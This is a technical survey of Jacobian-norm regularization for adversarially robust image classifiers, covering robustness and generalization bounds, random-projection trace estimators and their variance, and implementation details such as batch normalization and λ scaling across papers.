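For random noise the Frobenius norm gives an exact answer to first order. Suppose the noise n has mean zero, the same variance s² at every pixel and no correlation between pixels. To first order it changes logit k by Σᵢ Jₖᵢnᵢ, and the expected square of this is

Σᵢ Σⱼ Jₖᵢ Jₖⱼ E[nᵢnⱼ].

E[nᵢnⱼ] is s² when i = j and zero otherwise, which leaves s² Σᵢ Jₖᵢ². Adding up over all the logits,

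E ‖J n‖² = s² ‖J‖_F².

The noise doesn't have to be Gaussian, and the identity holds for every matrix J.

If the Jacobian has a Frobenius norm of 2, noise with standard deviation 0.1 changes the logits by a root-mean-square of 0.2. Over 3,072 pixels, this noise has an L2 length of about 5.5. In the linear approximation, an adversarial perturbation of the same length could change the logits by up to 5.5 times the Jacobian's spectral norm. With ten classes, the spectral norm lies between 0.63 and 2, so the adversarial perturbation could change the logits by between 17.5 and 55 times as much as the noise does.

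Blur, fog and brightness shifts alter many pixels together, so their effect depends on how the rows of J align with those changes. The penalty may well help against them, but the identity doesn't imply that it will.

The same calculation lies behind the Jacobian term in the denoising autoencoder's objective. With a squared-error loss and a ReLU network, that term is exactly s²‖J‖_F² as long as the noise is too small to switch any unit. For the cross-entropy, the leading extra term is

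(s²/2) trace( Jᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) J ),

where p is the vector of softmax probabilities. This term fades as the network becomes confident, like the loss-gradient penalty, so noise training and a logit penalty aren't interchangeable for classifiers.

*Unrolled gradients in disguise* makes a related argument for neural differential equations, in which a network G approximates the law of motion F of a physical system. Training through many simulated time steps keeps long predictions stable but takes a great deal of computation. The 2026 paper expands the error after two steps and finds terms that contain the Jacobian of G. A Frobenius penalty on that Jacobian limits how far earlier errors spread. A cheaper alternative trains on points interpolated along a trajectory, x + γF(x), where the error is to first order

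F(x) − G(x) + γ (J_F(x) − J_G(x)) F(x).

The formulas support a weaker claim than the equivalence stated in the abstract. Interpolation matches the learned Jacobian J to the true one along the direction of motion but doesn't restrict its overall size. In a classifier, however, small changes to the image don't change the correct label, so the target's Jacobian is zero and matching it means shrinking J. With noise in every direction, this becomes a penalty on the Frobenius norm.

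### The case for the spectral norm

The fooling-distance bound for the worst L2 perturbation also holds with the spectral norm in place of the Frobenius norm, and it is never weaker in that form. J_a − J_b is Jᵀ times a vector with 1 for class a, −1 for class b and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so ‖J_a − J_b‖ is at most √2 ‖J‖₂, which is never more than √2 ‖J‖_F.

Replacing the Frobenius norm with the spectral norm improves the bound most, by a factor of √C, when all C singular values are equal. For example, a Jacobian with ten perpendicular rows of length 0.63 has a spectral norm of 0.63, which raises the bound from 1.41 to the true value of 4.47. When only one singular value is nonzero, the two norms are equal and the bound does not change. Training can also lower the Frobenius norm by reducing sensitivity in directions that an attacker would never choose.

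Suppose an iterative attack looks for the perturbation of a given L2 length that moves the logits furthest, and all allowed perturbations stay within one linear region of a ReLU network. At each step, the forward pass multiplies the current perturbation by J, and the backward pass multiplies the result by Jᵀ. If the steps are very large, the attack keeps only the new direction, rescaled to the allowed length. Repeating this is the power method, a standard way to find the direction that a matrix stretches most. Adversarial training against this attack is therefore a form of spectral-norm regularization. The Frobenius penalty controls the same stretch only indirectly, and a single-step attack may stop far from the worst direction.

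This is a good reason to expect the Frobenius penalty to be a loose defense against iterative L2 attacks, but the exact equivalence holds only under strict conditions. PGD usually follows the cross-entropy gradient, which selects a particular combination of logits rather than the one that J stretches most. The allowed perturbations may also cross many linear regions.

The spectral norm doesn't solve the problem of shifted logits either. In the shifted toy classifier it is 21, but the direction of greatest stretch, (0, 1, 1), raises both logits equally and so doesn't change any decision.

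### From one image to its surroundings

All these bounds use J at the image itself. Over a finite distance, the change in the logits depends on the average Jacobian along the way, as Sokolić and colleagues prove:

f(x + d) − f(x) = ( ∫₀¹ J(x + td) dt ) d.

The penalty applies only at the starting point, t = 0, which is why the threshold network in the previous section could have zero penalty so close to a steep boundary.

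A guarantee requires a bound on the size of J throughout the neighborhood. If the spectral norm of J is at most M everywhere within a distance R of the image, the fooling distance is at least gap/(√2 M) or R, whichever is smaller. Sokolić and colleagues prove a theorem of this form, but their printed formula multiplies the gap by √2 instead of dividing by it, so the stated margin is twice what the proof supports. Finding M for a deep network is much harder than computing J at one point, and training with the penalty doesn't involve finding it.

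The Jacobian's Frobenius norm can change away from the data. Jakubovitz and Giryes measured its average on MNIST images before and after DeepFool altered them. It rose from 0.14 to 0.188 without a defense and from 0.0315 to 0.055 with the penalty. The penalty therefore lowered the norm at the altered images too, but the relative rise was 75% instead of 34%. DeepFool had to move the images further to fool the regularized network, so the two increases were measured over different distances.

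Sokolić and colleagues found a sharper contrast between training and test images. They trained networks of two to five layers on 5,000 MNIST images without any Jacobian penalty, normalizing the rows of each weight matrix. As depth increased, the Jacobian's largest spectral norm fell over the training images but rose over the test images, even though test accuracy improved. These were Jacobians of the softmax probabilities, and almost every network classified all its training images correctly, so growing confidence may explain the fall.

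### The sine-curve experiment

A large network could satisfy the penalty uselessly, by being flat at every training point and steep in between. Varga and colleagues tested whether training finds such solutions. They drew 100 values of x between −1 and 1 and set y to sin(5x) plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1. They fitted a ReLU network with five hidden layers of 64 units to this data, using the projected penalty.

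They also checked that the network could learn the useless solution, which is flat only at the data points. For each training point they added a second one at x + 0.001 with the same y, so a perfect fit had to be level across each pair. The network fit these data. But when they trained it on the original points with the penalty, the curve became smoother everywhere, and a larger λ made it smoother still. They concluded that the optimization process, not a lack of capacity, keeps the network away from the useless solution.

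The mean squared error against the true sine curve was lowest at λ = 0.03, where it was about a tenth of its value without the penalty. At λ = 0.001 the error was 48% higher than without the penalty, and at λ = 0.3 it was 4.5 times as high. The units of the published errors are doubtful, though the ratios may still be right. The lowest error is listed as 0.000016, but with noise this large, even estimating a single constant from 100 points leaves an expected squared error of 0.0001.

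A plausible explanation is that the penalty acts on whole segments of the ReLU network's graph, which here consists of straight segments. At each training point, the gradient of the penalty lowers the slope of the segment containing the point, all the way to the next kink. Nothing in this gradient favors placing a kink close to the point, which a narrow flat step would need.

The experiment doesn't settle the case of images. On a line from −1 to 1, 100 points are on average about 0.02 apart, so there is little room between them for unpenalized behavior. Images have thousands of dimensions, and an adversary can perturb a training image in any direction. Varga and colleagues also measured average error in a regression problem, not the steepest slope or the distance to the nearest wrong decision. Their result counts against the extreme version of the objection, but a classifier could be smooth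 on average and still have a decision boundary close to most images.

### A lower bound for random networks

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* runs the argument the other way, from a large Jacobian to the existence of adversarial examples. The networks have t convolutional layers with random, untrained weights and a final layer that produces one number, whose sign is the decision. With high probability, the Jacobian of the convolutional part satisfies

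‖J‖_F² ≥ ½ (0.1c²)ᵗ N,

where N is the number of outputs of the last convolutional layer and c is a constant that depends on the slope of the activation function. The average squared length of a row therefore has a lower limit that doesn't shrink as the image grows. The proof uses the noise identity, with a random vector of ones and minus ones as the noise.

A large gradient at one point doesn't prove that the network is fragile, just as a small one doesn't prove that it is robust, because the gradient can change nearby. The proof therefore shows that, for some constants A and g, the output is at most A in size, the gradient has length at least g, and the gradient changes by at most g/3 within a distance of 2A/g. Following the gradient over that distance then moves the output by at least 4A/3, which is enough to reverse its sign. The distance stays constant while the length of a typical image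 grows like √D, so for large images the perturbation is tiny relative to the image.

The theorem covers smooth activation functions but not ReLU. The bound on the Jacobian is also informative only for very wide layers. With 1,024 image positions and three layers, the stated probability is positive only if every layer has more than about 1,700 channels. The result describes networks before training, so it does not limit how far a penalty could lower the norm once training starts.

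### The curvature argument

Jakubovitz and Giryes offer a second justification, based on the shape of the decision boundary. Earlier work had found that positively curved boundaries make a network easier to fool with universal perturbations, meaning single small perturbations that work on many images. Curvature depends on the Hessian of each logit, its matrix of second derivatives. Jakubovitz and Giryes replace the Hessian of logit k with JₖᵀJₖ, the outer product of its gradient with itself. For classes a and b, their measure of curvature becomes

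(J_a · x)² − (J_b · x)² ≤ ‖J‖_F² ‖x‖²,

so a smaller Frobenius norm appears to limit positive curvature.

The approximation fails for the networks they trained. Their MNIST classifier uses ReLU units and max pooling, so its logits are piecewise linear and their Hessians are zero almost everywhere, but the outer product is nonzero wherever the gradient is nonzero. For the first logit of the toy classifier, the gradient (2, 1, 0) gives an outer product with nonzero entries of 4, 2 and 1, although a linear function has no curvature. In a ReLU network the boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at creases, and the gradient at one image contains no information about where the creases are or how sharply they bend.

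The argument also fails for smooth activation functions. Doubling the logits leaves the decision boundary unchanged, but it doubles their Hessians and quadruples the outer products of their gradients, so the outer products can't approximate the Hessians at both scales. Outer products of gradients do approximate the Hessian of a squared-error loss when the errors are small, but there is no similar reason to use them for the Hessians of the logits. The penalty may still straighten decision boundaries in practice, but this derivation gives no reason to expect it.

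### Bounds on test error

The other theoretical case for the penalty concerns generalization, the difference between a network's error on its training data and on new data. Sokolić and colleagues bound this difference using the classification margin γ, the distance from a training image to the nearest decision boundary. They assume that the images lie on a regular k-dimensional surface, that a constant B describes the surface's size and shape, and that every training image has a margin above γ. For m independent training images and C classes, with probability at least 1 − δ,

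generalization error ≤ √( log 2 · C · 2ᵏ⁺¹ · Bᵏ / (γᵏ m) ) + √( 2 log(1/δ) / m ).

The proof covers the surface with balls of radius γ/2. Two images in the same ball are less than γ apart, so the network correctly classifies a new image that shares a ball and a label with a training image. The more training images there are per ball, the better the training error represents the test error. If the Jacobian has a small spectral norm throughout the neighborhood of each training image, the margin γ is guaranteed to be large.

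Unlike some earlier bounds, this one doesn't grow with the network's depth or width when γ is fixed, but it is far too large to predict real test errors. With ten classes, a ten-dimensional surface, B equal to 2γ and 50,000 training images, the first term is about 17, although the difference between two error rates can't exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 1.5 billion images. The bound is more useful as a qualitative reason why margins should help, particularly when there are few training images.

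Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, extend the analysis to the loss under attack. The cross-entropy changes by at most √2 for each unit of L2 change in the logits. So to first order, an attack of L2 size ε raises the loss by at most √2 ε ‖J‖_F, and this is no more than

ε/2 + ε ‖J‖_F².

The ordinary penalty with λ = ε thus gives an approximate upper bound on the adversarial loss, apart from the constant ε/2. For L-infinity attacks, the sum of the absolute values of J's entries replaces the squared norm. Wu and Li multiply the penalty by an adjustable factor because the bound may regularize too strongly. With a factor below 1, the result is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound.

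Their generalization theorem applies to this penalized loss, not to the true adversarial loss. It assumes fully connected ReLU networks without biases, bounded inputs, weights and losses, and a limit r on the average squared Frobenius norm over the training images. The gap between expected and training loss then depends on two Rademacher complexities, which measure how well a class of functions can match random signs. For the penalty term, the bound on this complexity is

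12 r √(P/n) ( √|log(3RK/r)| + √(π/2) ),

where P is the number of weights, n the number of training images, R the limit on the norm of all the weights and K a constant that depends on R and the depth. A smaller r reduces the leading factor, which is the theoretical benefit of the penalty. But the bound grows with the size of the network. In Wu and Li's own MNIST experiment, with roughly 110,000 weights, 1,000 training images and an average squared norm of 3.1, it exceeds 480 even without the logarithm.

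The proof also has a gap. It relies on a lemma that the squared norm of J changes by at most a constant times the change in the weights. This is false for ReLU networks because J jumps when a unit switches on or off, as Varga and colleagues had already pointed out. For example, a unit with weights (0.001, 1) is active at the input (1, 0), and its gradient has a squared norm of about 1. With weights (−0.001, 1), the unit is inactive and its gradient is zero. Wu and Li exclude units whose pre-activation is exactly zero, but the pre-activations here are 0.001 and −0.001.

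Their experiment fits the first-order argument better than the generalization theorem. Under PGD attacks of L2 size 0.5, the strongest penalty they report raised test accuracy from 69.2% to 87.6%. Accuracy on attacked training images rose from 81.8% to 98.9%, so the gap between training and test accuracy shrank only from 12.6 to 11.3 points. Nearly all the improvement in test accuracy came from fitting the training images more robustly rather than from the better generalization that the theorem addresses.

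## Mathematical analysis of the random-projection estimator

The projected penalty takes one backward pass to compute, while the exact penalty takes C. The projected penalty equals the exact one on average, but for a single image it can easily be off by a factor of two. The size of the error depends on the Jacobian and on how the random numbers are drawn.

### One gradient in place of C

Let v be a vector of C random numbers, one per logit. The derivative of the scalar v·f(x) = Σₖ vₖfₖ(x) with respect to pixel i is Σₖ vₖJₖᵢ, because differentiation is linear and v doesn't depend on the image. The gradient of v·f(x) is therefore vᵀJ, a random weighted sum of the rows of J. One backward pass computes it without forming J.

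With Jₖ for row k of J, the squared length of the weighted sum is

‖vᵀJ‖² = vᵀJJᵀv = Σₖ Σₗ vₖvₗ (Jₖ · Jₗ).

Suppose that v has identity covariance, meaning that E[vₖvₗ] is 1 when k = l and 0 otherwise. Taking the expectation then removes every term with k ≠ l and leaves Σₖ ‖Jₖ‖², so

E ‖vᵀJ‖² = ‖J‖_F².

The estimator uses the noise identity with J transposed, so the random numbers weight the logits instead of perturbing the pixels. The projected penalty is ‖vᵀJ‖², where v is a random vector drawn again for every image at every training step.

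The estimator needs a random v rather than a fixed one. *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) trained an image generator against a critic, a network that tries to distinguish generated images from real ones and outputs many logits per image. The customary penalty for such a critic uses the gradient of the average logit, which is equivalent to giving every entry of v the same fixed value. This penalty measures only the mean row of J, so it is zero whenever the rows cancel, even if they are large. It would be a particularly bad choice for a softmax classifier, whose decisions don't depend on the mean row. When *ROAD* used random signs for v instead, the generator's FID, a measure of the distance between generated and real images, improved from 12.08 to 11.03.

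The estimate also depends on the scale of v. Hoffman and colleagues use vectors of length 1, so they must multiply the result by C. Their algorithm includes this factor, but their printed formula for averaging several projections omits it. Varga and colleagues divide by C in one of their definitions but not in their printed code. With ten classes, a missing or extra factor of C changes the effective λ tenfold.

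### Hutchinson's trace estimator

The trace of a square matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, and the trace of JJᵀ is ‖J‖_F². The projected penalty is therefore a special case of a general method that estimates the trace of a matrix A as vᵀAv, using only the product of A with a vector. The method is usually called Hutchinson's estimator, after M. F. Hutchinson's 1989 paper *A stochastic estimator of the trace of the influence matrix for Laplacian smoothing splines*. The influence matrix maps noisy data to the values of a fitted smooth curve or surface, and its trace is the effective number of parameters in the fit.

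Versions of the estimator existed before Hutchinson's work. *The Lanczos algorithm for matrix functions* (2024) notes that Hutchinson's abstract cites Girard's 1987 work. Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa (2026), in *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing*, call the method the Girard–Hutchinson estimator and mention 1970s versions from quantum physics.

### Four choices of random vector

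All distributions with identity covariance give unbiased estimates, but their variances differ. Let T = ‖J‖_F² be the true value and S = ‖JJᵀ‖_F² the sum of the fourth powers of J's singular values. The relative error in the table is the standard deviation of one estimate divided by T, for the worst-case Jacobian.

| Choice of v | Variance | Largest relative error, C = 10 | Largest relative error, C = 1,000 |
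|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian: independent standard normal entries | 2S | 141% | 141% |
| Spherical: uniform on the sphere of radius √C | (2CS − 2T²)/(C + 2) | 122% | 141% |
| Random signs: each entry 1 or −1 | 2(S − Σₖ ‖Jₖ‖⁴) | 134% | 141% |
| Random class: √C for one class, 0 for the rest | C Σₖ ‖Jₖ‖⁴ − T² | 300% | 3,161% |

The Gaussian formula holds because rotating a standard Gaussian vector doesn't change its distribution. In the eigenvector basis of JJᵀ, the estimate is therefore a sum of squared independent standard normal variables, each multiplied by a squared singular value of J. The square of a standard normal variable has variance 2, so the estimate has variance 2S.

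A spherical vector is a Gaussian one rescaled to length √C. Hoffman and colleagues derive its variance by integrating over all rotations. Epperly and colleagues write the same quantity as 2C/(C + 2) times the sum of squared deviations of the squared singular values from their mean. If all C singular values are equal, the spherical estimate is exact. The Gaussian estimate still fluctuates because the length of v does, with a relative error of 45% for ten classes. Since S is at most T², the variance of the spherical estimate divided by T² is at most

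2(C − 1)/(C + 2),

which is Hoffman and colleagues' bound. A Jacobian of rank one reaches it.

With random signs, vₖ² is always 1, so the terms with k = l add up to exactly T. All the error comes from the dot products between different logits' gradients, so the estimate is exact if those gradients are perpendicular.

The random-class estimate is C times the squared norm of the gradient of one randomly chosen logit. It is exact if all the logits' gradients have the same length. If only one of a thousand logits has a nonzero gradient, the estimate is a thousand times too large in one draw out of a thousand, on average, and zero in the rest. Epperly and colleagues advise against such single-coordinate projection vectors unless the structure of the matrix calls for them. In Varga and colleagues' experiments, the random-class penalty did better than the unpenalized baseline but worse than the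 Gaussian penalty.

According to Martinsson and Tropp's *Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra* (2020), random signs give the estimator the lowest variance of any vector with independent entries and identity covariance. Epperly's thesis, *Make the most of what you have* (2025), explains that spherical vectors give the lowest worst-case variance over any family of matrices that rotation leaves unchanged. Gaussian vectors never give a lower variance than either of these. They are used in Jacobian penalties mostly for convenience, and Varga and colleagues saw no difference in practice between Gaussian and spherical vectors.

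### A worked example

For a classifier with two logits whose gradients are perpendicular and have lengths 3 and 1, JJᵀ is diagonal with entries 9 and 1, so the squared Frobenius norm of J is 10. Random-sign vectors give an estimate of 9 + 1 = 10 on every draw. Choosing a class at random gives 18 or 2 with equal probability, a variance of 64. The sum of the squared entries of JJᵀ is S = 81 + 1 = 82, so the variance is 2 × 82 = 164 for Gaussian vectors and (4 × 82 − 2 × 100)/4 = 32 for spherical ones.

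For the toy classifier from the first section, whose Jacobian has rows (2, 1, 0) and (−2, 0, 1), JJᵀ has 5 on the diagonal and −4 off it. This is the same matrix after a 45-degree rotation of the logits, so the true value is still 10 and S is still 82. But the random-sign estimator now gives 2 when the signs are equal and 18 when they are opposite, while the random-class estimator always gives 2 × 5 = 10.

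| Choice of v | Variance, perpendicular gradients | Variance, toy classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 164 | 164 |
| Spherical | 32 | 32 |
| Random signs | 0 | 64 |
| Random class | 64 | 0 |

If the off-diagonal entries are 4 instead of −4, giving [[5, 4], [4, 5]], the two outcomes for random signs swap and all four variances stay the same. The Gaussian and spherical variances depend only on the singular values of J. The other two also depend on how the sensitivity is divided among the individual logits, so neither is better for every network. Even the spherical estimate has a standard deviation of 5.7 in this example, more than half the true value.

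### How noisy the estimate is for trained networks

In all the worst cases, J has rank one. If the total is spread over many singular values, the errors partly cancel. The Gaussian variance is at most 2T² divided by the stable rank, which is ‖J‖_F² divided by ‖J‖₂². *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* reports an average stable rank of 32 for a wide residual network trained without a penalty on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. At that value, the relative error of one projection of one image is at most about 25% for Gaussian vectors and 20% for spherical ones. This measurement is consistent with the speculation by Hoffman and colleagues that the noise might be lower with many classes.

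Training with the penalty might make the estimate noisier. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* proves that, under a limit on the norm of J and the accompanying offset, the training loss is lowest when J has rank one and its rows are all multiples of the training image. The proof requires that the network can fit each image independently. With cross-entropy loss and ten classes, the correct logit's gradient is then nine times as long as each of the others and points the opposite way. For this Jacobian, the variance formulas give relative errors of 267% for a random class, 141% for Gaussian vectors, 122% for spherical ones and 61% for random signs. Random signs have the smallest error because they count the correct logit's contribution exactly, and that contribution is nine tenths of the squared Frobenius norm.

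Real networks may stay far from this extreme. In the *Matrix-Free* experiments on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the average stable rank was 30.9 without a penalty and 27.8 with the Frobenius penalty. The unpenalized figure alone varied by 4.3 between runs.

A single projection gives only a rough estimate of a trained network's Jacobian norm at one image. Epperly and colleagues show that, for any matrix, the square root of one Gaussian estimate lies within a factor of ten of the true norm with a probability of at least 92%. Two projections raise this bound to 99%, and three to 99.9%. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of projections, so each further decimal digit of precision takes a hundred times as many.

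### Averaging over a batch

Training needs only the average penalty over a batch of images. If each image has its own independent v, the errors are uncorrelated and partly cancel. With B images whose Jacobians have similar norms, the relative error of the average is the single-image relative error divided by √B. For ten classes and spherical vectors, the worst-case relative error falls from 122% for one image to 12% for a batch of 100. Using three projections per image instead of one would reduce it to 7%.

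The cancellation is weaker if a few images dominate. If ten of the 100 images accounted equally for all the sensitivity, the worst-case error would be 39%. Using the same v for the whole batch would also weaken it, since images with similar Jacobians would then have similar errors.

One backward pass is enough even when each image in the batch has its own random vector v. The gradient of the sum of v·f(x) over the batch contains each image's projection, provided that each image's logits depend only on that image. Batch normalization breaks this condition during training because it rescales activations using statistics of the whole batch.

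### The gradient with respect to the weights

What changes the network is the gradient of the penalty with respect to the weights. For a fixed v and a single weight w, the derivative of the projected penalty is

vᵀ (∂(JJᵀ)/∂w) v.

The derivative of the projected penalty with respect to a weight w is also a trace estimate, for the matrix ∂(JJᵀ)/∂w. Its expectation is the trace of that matrix, which is the derivative of ‖J‖_F². So the gradient of the projected penalty is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the exact penalty, and a stochastic gradient descent step has the same expected direction with either penalty.

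The argument fails for the unsquared norm that Jakubovitz and Giryes penalize, because the square root of an unbiased estimate is too small on average. For the classifier with perpendicular gradients, sampling a class at random gives an estimate of √18 or √2. The average of these is 2.83, while the true norm is 3.16.

Hoffman and colleagues' bound of 2(C − 1)/(C + 2) applies to the value of the penalty, not to its gradient. JJᵀ has no negative eigenvalues, so its trace can't be small unless the whole matrix is small. The derivative of JJᵀ with respect to a weight can have eigenvalues of both signs, and Martinsson and Tropp warn that for general matrices the variance may no longer be comparable with the trace. Suppose that increasing some weight raises the 9 in the example above and lowers the 1 at the same rate. The derivative matrix then has 1 and −1 on its diagonal, so the exact penalty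 has zero gradient with respect to this weight. But the spherical estimate of that gradient has a variance of 2, and the estimate from a random class is either 2 or −2 at every step.

Random draws of v add noise to the gradient, on top of the noise stochastic gradient descent already has from using a different batch at each step. With a small learning rate, the weights barely change over dozens of steps, so the errors from successive draws largely cancel. The noise matters more when λ or the learning rate is large, or when the batch is small. With gradient clipping or Adam, an unbiased gradient doesn't guarantee an unbiased step. Clipping shortens long gradients, and Adam divides each weight's step by a running root-mean-square of its gradients, so extra noise tends to shorten Adam's steps.

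### Projecting the input instead of the output

Instead of multiplying J on the left by v, we can multiply it on the right by a random vector u with D entries and identity covariance, because the noise identity also gives E ‖Ju‖² = ‖J‖_F². The product Ju is the rate at which the logits change as the image moves in the direction u. Forward-mode differentiation computes it by carrying derivatives forward through the layers.

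For Gaussian vectors, the variance is the same whether the projection is on the input or output side, because JᵀJ and JJᵀ have the same nonzero eigenvalues. For spherical vectors, projecting on the input side replaces C with D in the formula, so the variance is higher whenever there are more pixels than classes. In the toy classifier, which has three pixels and two logits, the variance is 58.4 on the input side and 32 on the output side. With 3,072 pixels, spherical vectors on the input side give an estimate almost as noisy as Gaussian ones do.

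With random signs, either the input side or the output side can have the lower variance. The toy classifier's variance is 32 on the input side and 64 on the output side because its first pixel accounts for eight tenths of the total, and random signs count each pixel's own contribution exactly. In an image with thousands of pixels, each pixel usually contributes very little, so the input side's advantage disappears.

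Projecting on the output side also takes less computation for a classifier. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* explains that this method reuses the forward pass already made for the classification loss, whereas the input-side version in PyTorch needs an additional one. In an MNIST experiment that compared several related penalties and tuned the number of projections, a single Gaussian projection on the output side worked best, both for aligning the Jacobian with the images and for robustness. Evidently the noise of a single projection did not limit the results there.

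An input-side projection suits a network with few inputs and many outputs better, such as a decoder that turns a short feature vector into an image. It can also avoid derivatives with respect to the input, because (f(x + εu) − f(x))/ε approximates Ju when ε is small. Training then uses ordinary backpropagation through two forward passes instead of differentiating a gradient.

Restricting the random vector changes what the penalty measures. The sparse-data paper removes u's component along the image x, so the penalty excludes sensitivity in that direction. On the output side, subtracting the mean of v's entries from each entry gives an unbiased estimate of Σₖ ‖Jₖ − m‖², the part of the squared norm that affects decisions. For the toy classifier, equal signs give 0 and opposite signs give 18, which average to the correct value of 9. Multiplying this estimate by C gives an estimate of the Cross-Lipschitz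 penalty from a single backward pass.

### What variance reduction could add

If a training step uses several projections per image, the simplest improvement is to make the projection vectors perpendicular. C perpendicular vectors of length √C give the exact penalty, whatever their orientation. Using n perpendicular vectors in a random orientation, instead of n independent spherical vectors, multiplies the variance by (C − n)/(C − 1). For ten classes and five projections, this reduces the worst-case error for one image from 55% to 41%.

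*Hutch++* (Meyer, Musco and colleagues, 2020) multiplies the matrix by a few random vectors and builds a set of perpendicular directions from the results. These directions tend to line up with the eigenvectors of the matrix's largest eigenvalues. The method computes the trace over them exactly and estimates the remainder with random vectors. For a matrix without negative eigenvalues, the error is inversely proportional to the number of matrix-vector products instead of its square root. A later method, XTrace, uses each random vector both to find the directions and to estimate the remainder, which avoids having to choose how many to use for each.

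Hutch++ greatly reduces the number of products needed for an accurate trace. By the bounds in Epperly and colleagues' survey, a relative error of 10% can take 200 products with plain Gaussian vectors, but at most 57 with Hutch++. Hutch++ compares less favorably for the Jacobian penalty. Each product with JJᵀ takes a backward pass and a forward-mode pass, so 57 products take 114 passes, while the exact penalty for ten classes takes only ten. With 1,000 classes, Hutch++ would take far fewer passes than the exact penalty, but still about a hundred times as many as a single projection.

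Keeping the same directions for many training steps could save computation. The estimate and its gradient stay unbiased for any set of directions that doesn't depend on the remaining random vectors, so slightly outdated directions would only weaken the variance reduction. Each step would still need one backward pass per direction.

The *Matrix-Free* paper tested a variance-reduced estimator of the largest row norm, rather than the Frobenius norm, on the Jacobian J of a CIFAR-100 network. The estimator converged much faster than the plain version, and the number of products it needed was consistent with the rank of J, which is at most 100. However, 100 backward passes would have computed J exactly, and the paper used the plain version for training.

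## Training runs that compare the projected and exact penalties

One random projection gives a poor estimate of the penalty for a single image. However, Varga et al. and Hoffman et al. each trained networks with the projected and exact penalties and found practically no difference in the results. Both used MNIST, which has only ten classes, so the exact penalty is practical to compute.

### The algorithm

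For a batch of B images, Hoffman and colleagues' algorithm runs as follows:

1. Run the network forward to get the logits f(xₙ) of every image, keeping a record of how they depend on the pixels.
2. For each image, draw C independent standard normal numbers and divide them by the length of the vector they form. This gives a random vector vₙ of length 1.
3. Add up vₙ·f(xₙ) over the batch to get a single number s.
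4. Run one backward pass from s to the pixels, which gives a gradient gₙ for each image.
5. Compute R = (C/B) Σ ‖gₙ‖², the projected penalty averaged over the batch.
6. Add (λ/2)R to the average cross-entropy, differentiate the total with respect to the weights, and update them.

For several projections, repeat steps 2 to 5 and average the results.

For example, a batch might contain the toy classifier's image twice, with v₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and v₂ = (0.6, −0.8). The gradients are (−0.4, 0.6, 0.8) and (2.8, 0.6, −0.8), with squared lengths of 1.16 and 8.84. Multiplying these by C = 2 gives estimates of 2.32 and 17.68, whose average happens to equal the true value, 10.

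Step 6 differentiates a derivative, so the software must record the backward pass in step 4 as well as the forward pass. PyTorch records the backward pass only if the programmer sets the `create_graph` option. If a program keeps the forward pass in memory but leaves this option off, it raises no error and still prints a penalty, but that penalty is a constant and has no effect on the weights.

Facebook's *jacobian_regularizer*, the PyTorch library that accompanies Hoffman and colleagues' paper, implements these steps. A comment in its code gives the length of the random vectors as √C, but the code makes them length 1 and multiplies the penalty by C later. Removing that factor because of the comment would make the penalty C times too small. The library can also compute the exact penalty by using a one-hot vector for each class in turn instead of random vectors. Because its random projections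 are independent, using ten of them for a ten-class model would take as long as computing the exact penalty, and the estimate would still be noisy.

### Batch normalization

A single backward pass gives each image's own projection only if its logits don't depend on the other images. Batch normalization breaks this condition in training mode, because it subtracts each feature's batch mean and divides by its batch standard deviation. Write Jₙₘ for the Jacobian of image n's logits with respect to image m's pixels. With a separate random vector for each image, the expected penalty at image m becomes

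Σₙ ‖Jₙₘ‖_F²

instead of ‖Jₘₘ‖_F² alone. For a single normalized feature, the other images contribute about 2/B of this sum, which is 6% for a batch of 32 and 2% for a batch of 100. The share could be larger in a deep network with many such layers.

Sharing one random vector across the batch, as Varga and colleagues' printed code does, makes the problem much worse. The expected penalty is then ‖Σₙ Jₙₘ‖_F², which measures how the logits summed over the batch respond to changes in image m. If a linear output layer directly follows batch normalization, the normalized features always have the same sum over the batch, so the summed logits can't change and the penalty is zero for any weights. A ReLU between the two layers prevents exact cancellation, but much of the penalty could still cancel.

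Varga and colleagues' results with 2,000 MNIST training images only partly fit this explanation. The projected penalty raised accuracy from 96.99% to 97.59% in a plain network, but only from 96.89% to 96.94% in one with batch normalization. However, the loss-gradient penalty, which uses no random vector, did not raise accuracy with batch normalization either, and the projected penalty did help a batch-normalized residual network on CIFAR-10.

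The simplest fix is to compute the penalty with the normalization statistics frozen, as they are at test time, but this takes a second forward pass. Layer normalization avoids the problem because it computes its statistics separately for each image.

MathWorks' MATLAB example *Train Robust Deep Learning Network with Jacobian Regularization* uses three batch normalization layers in training mode and batches of 32. It draws a separate vector for each image, so the distortion may be small. Its network ends in a softmax layer, which is a more important difference from Hoffman and colleagues' method. The code therefore penalizes the Jacobian of the probabilities, which shrinks as the network becomes confident. This may be why the example can use λ = 1, a hundred times Hoffman and colleagues' value for MNIST.

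### Converting λ between papers

Because of the missing and extra factors of C in the published formulas, and the factor of one half, the same λ can give very different penalties. The table shows the average weight each version puts on ‖J‖_F² when λ is 0.01.

| Version | Weight on the squared norm | 10 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman and colleagues, algorithm and code | λ/2 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
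| Hoffman and colleagues, printed formula for several projections | λ/(2C) | 0.0005 | 0.000005 |
| Varga and colleagues, printed code | λ | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Varga and colleagues, definition that divides by C | λ/C | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* | λ | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The largest weight is 20 times the smallest for ten classes and 2,000 times the smallest for a thousand. In one MNIST experiment, Varga and colleagues found that λ = 0.03 worked best, which could mean a weight of 0.03 or 0.003, depending on which of their two versions they ran.

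The strength of the penalty also depends on how the inputs are scaled. Hoffman and colleagues divide MNIST pixels by 0.3081, and the penalty uses derivatives with respect to these rescaled values. The squared norm is therefore 0.095 times what it would be for pixels between 0 and 1. Their CIFAR-10 preprocessing doubles the pixel values, which makes the factor 0.25. They used λ = 0.01 for both datasets, so the penalty relative to the original pixels was 2.6 times as strong on CIFAR-10.

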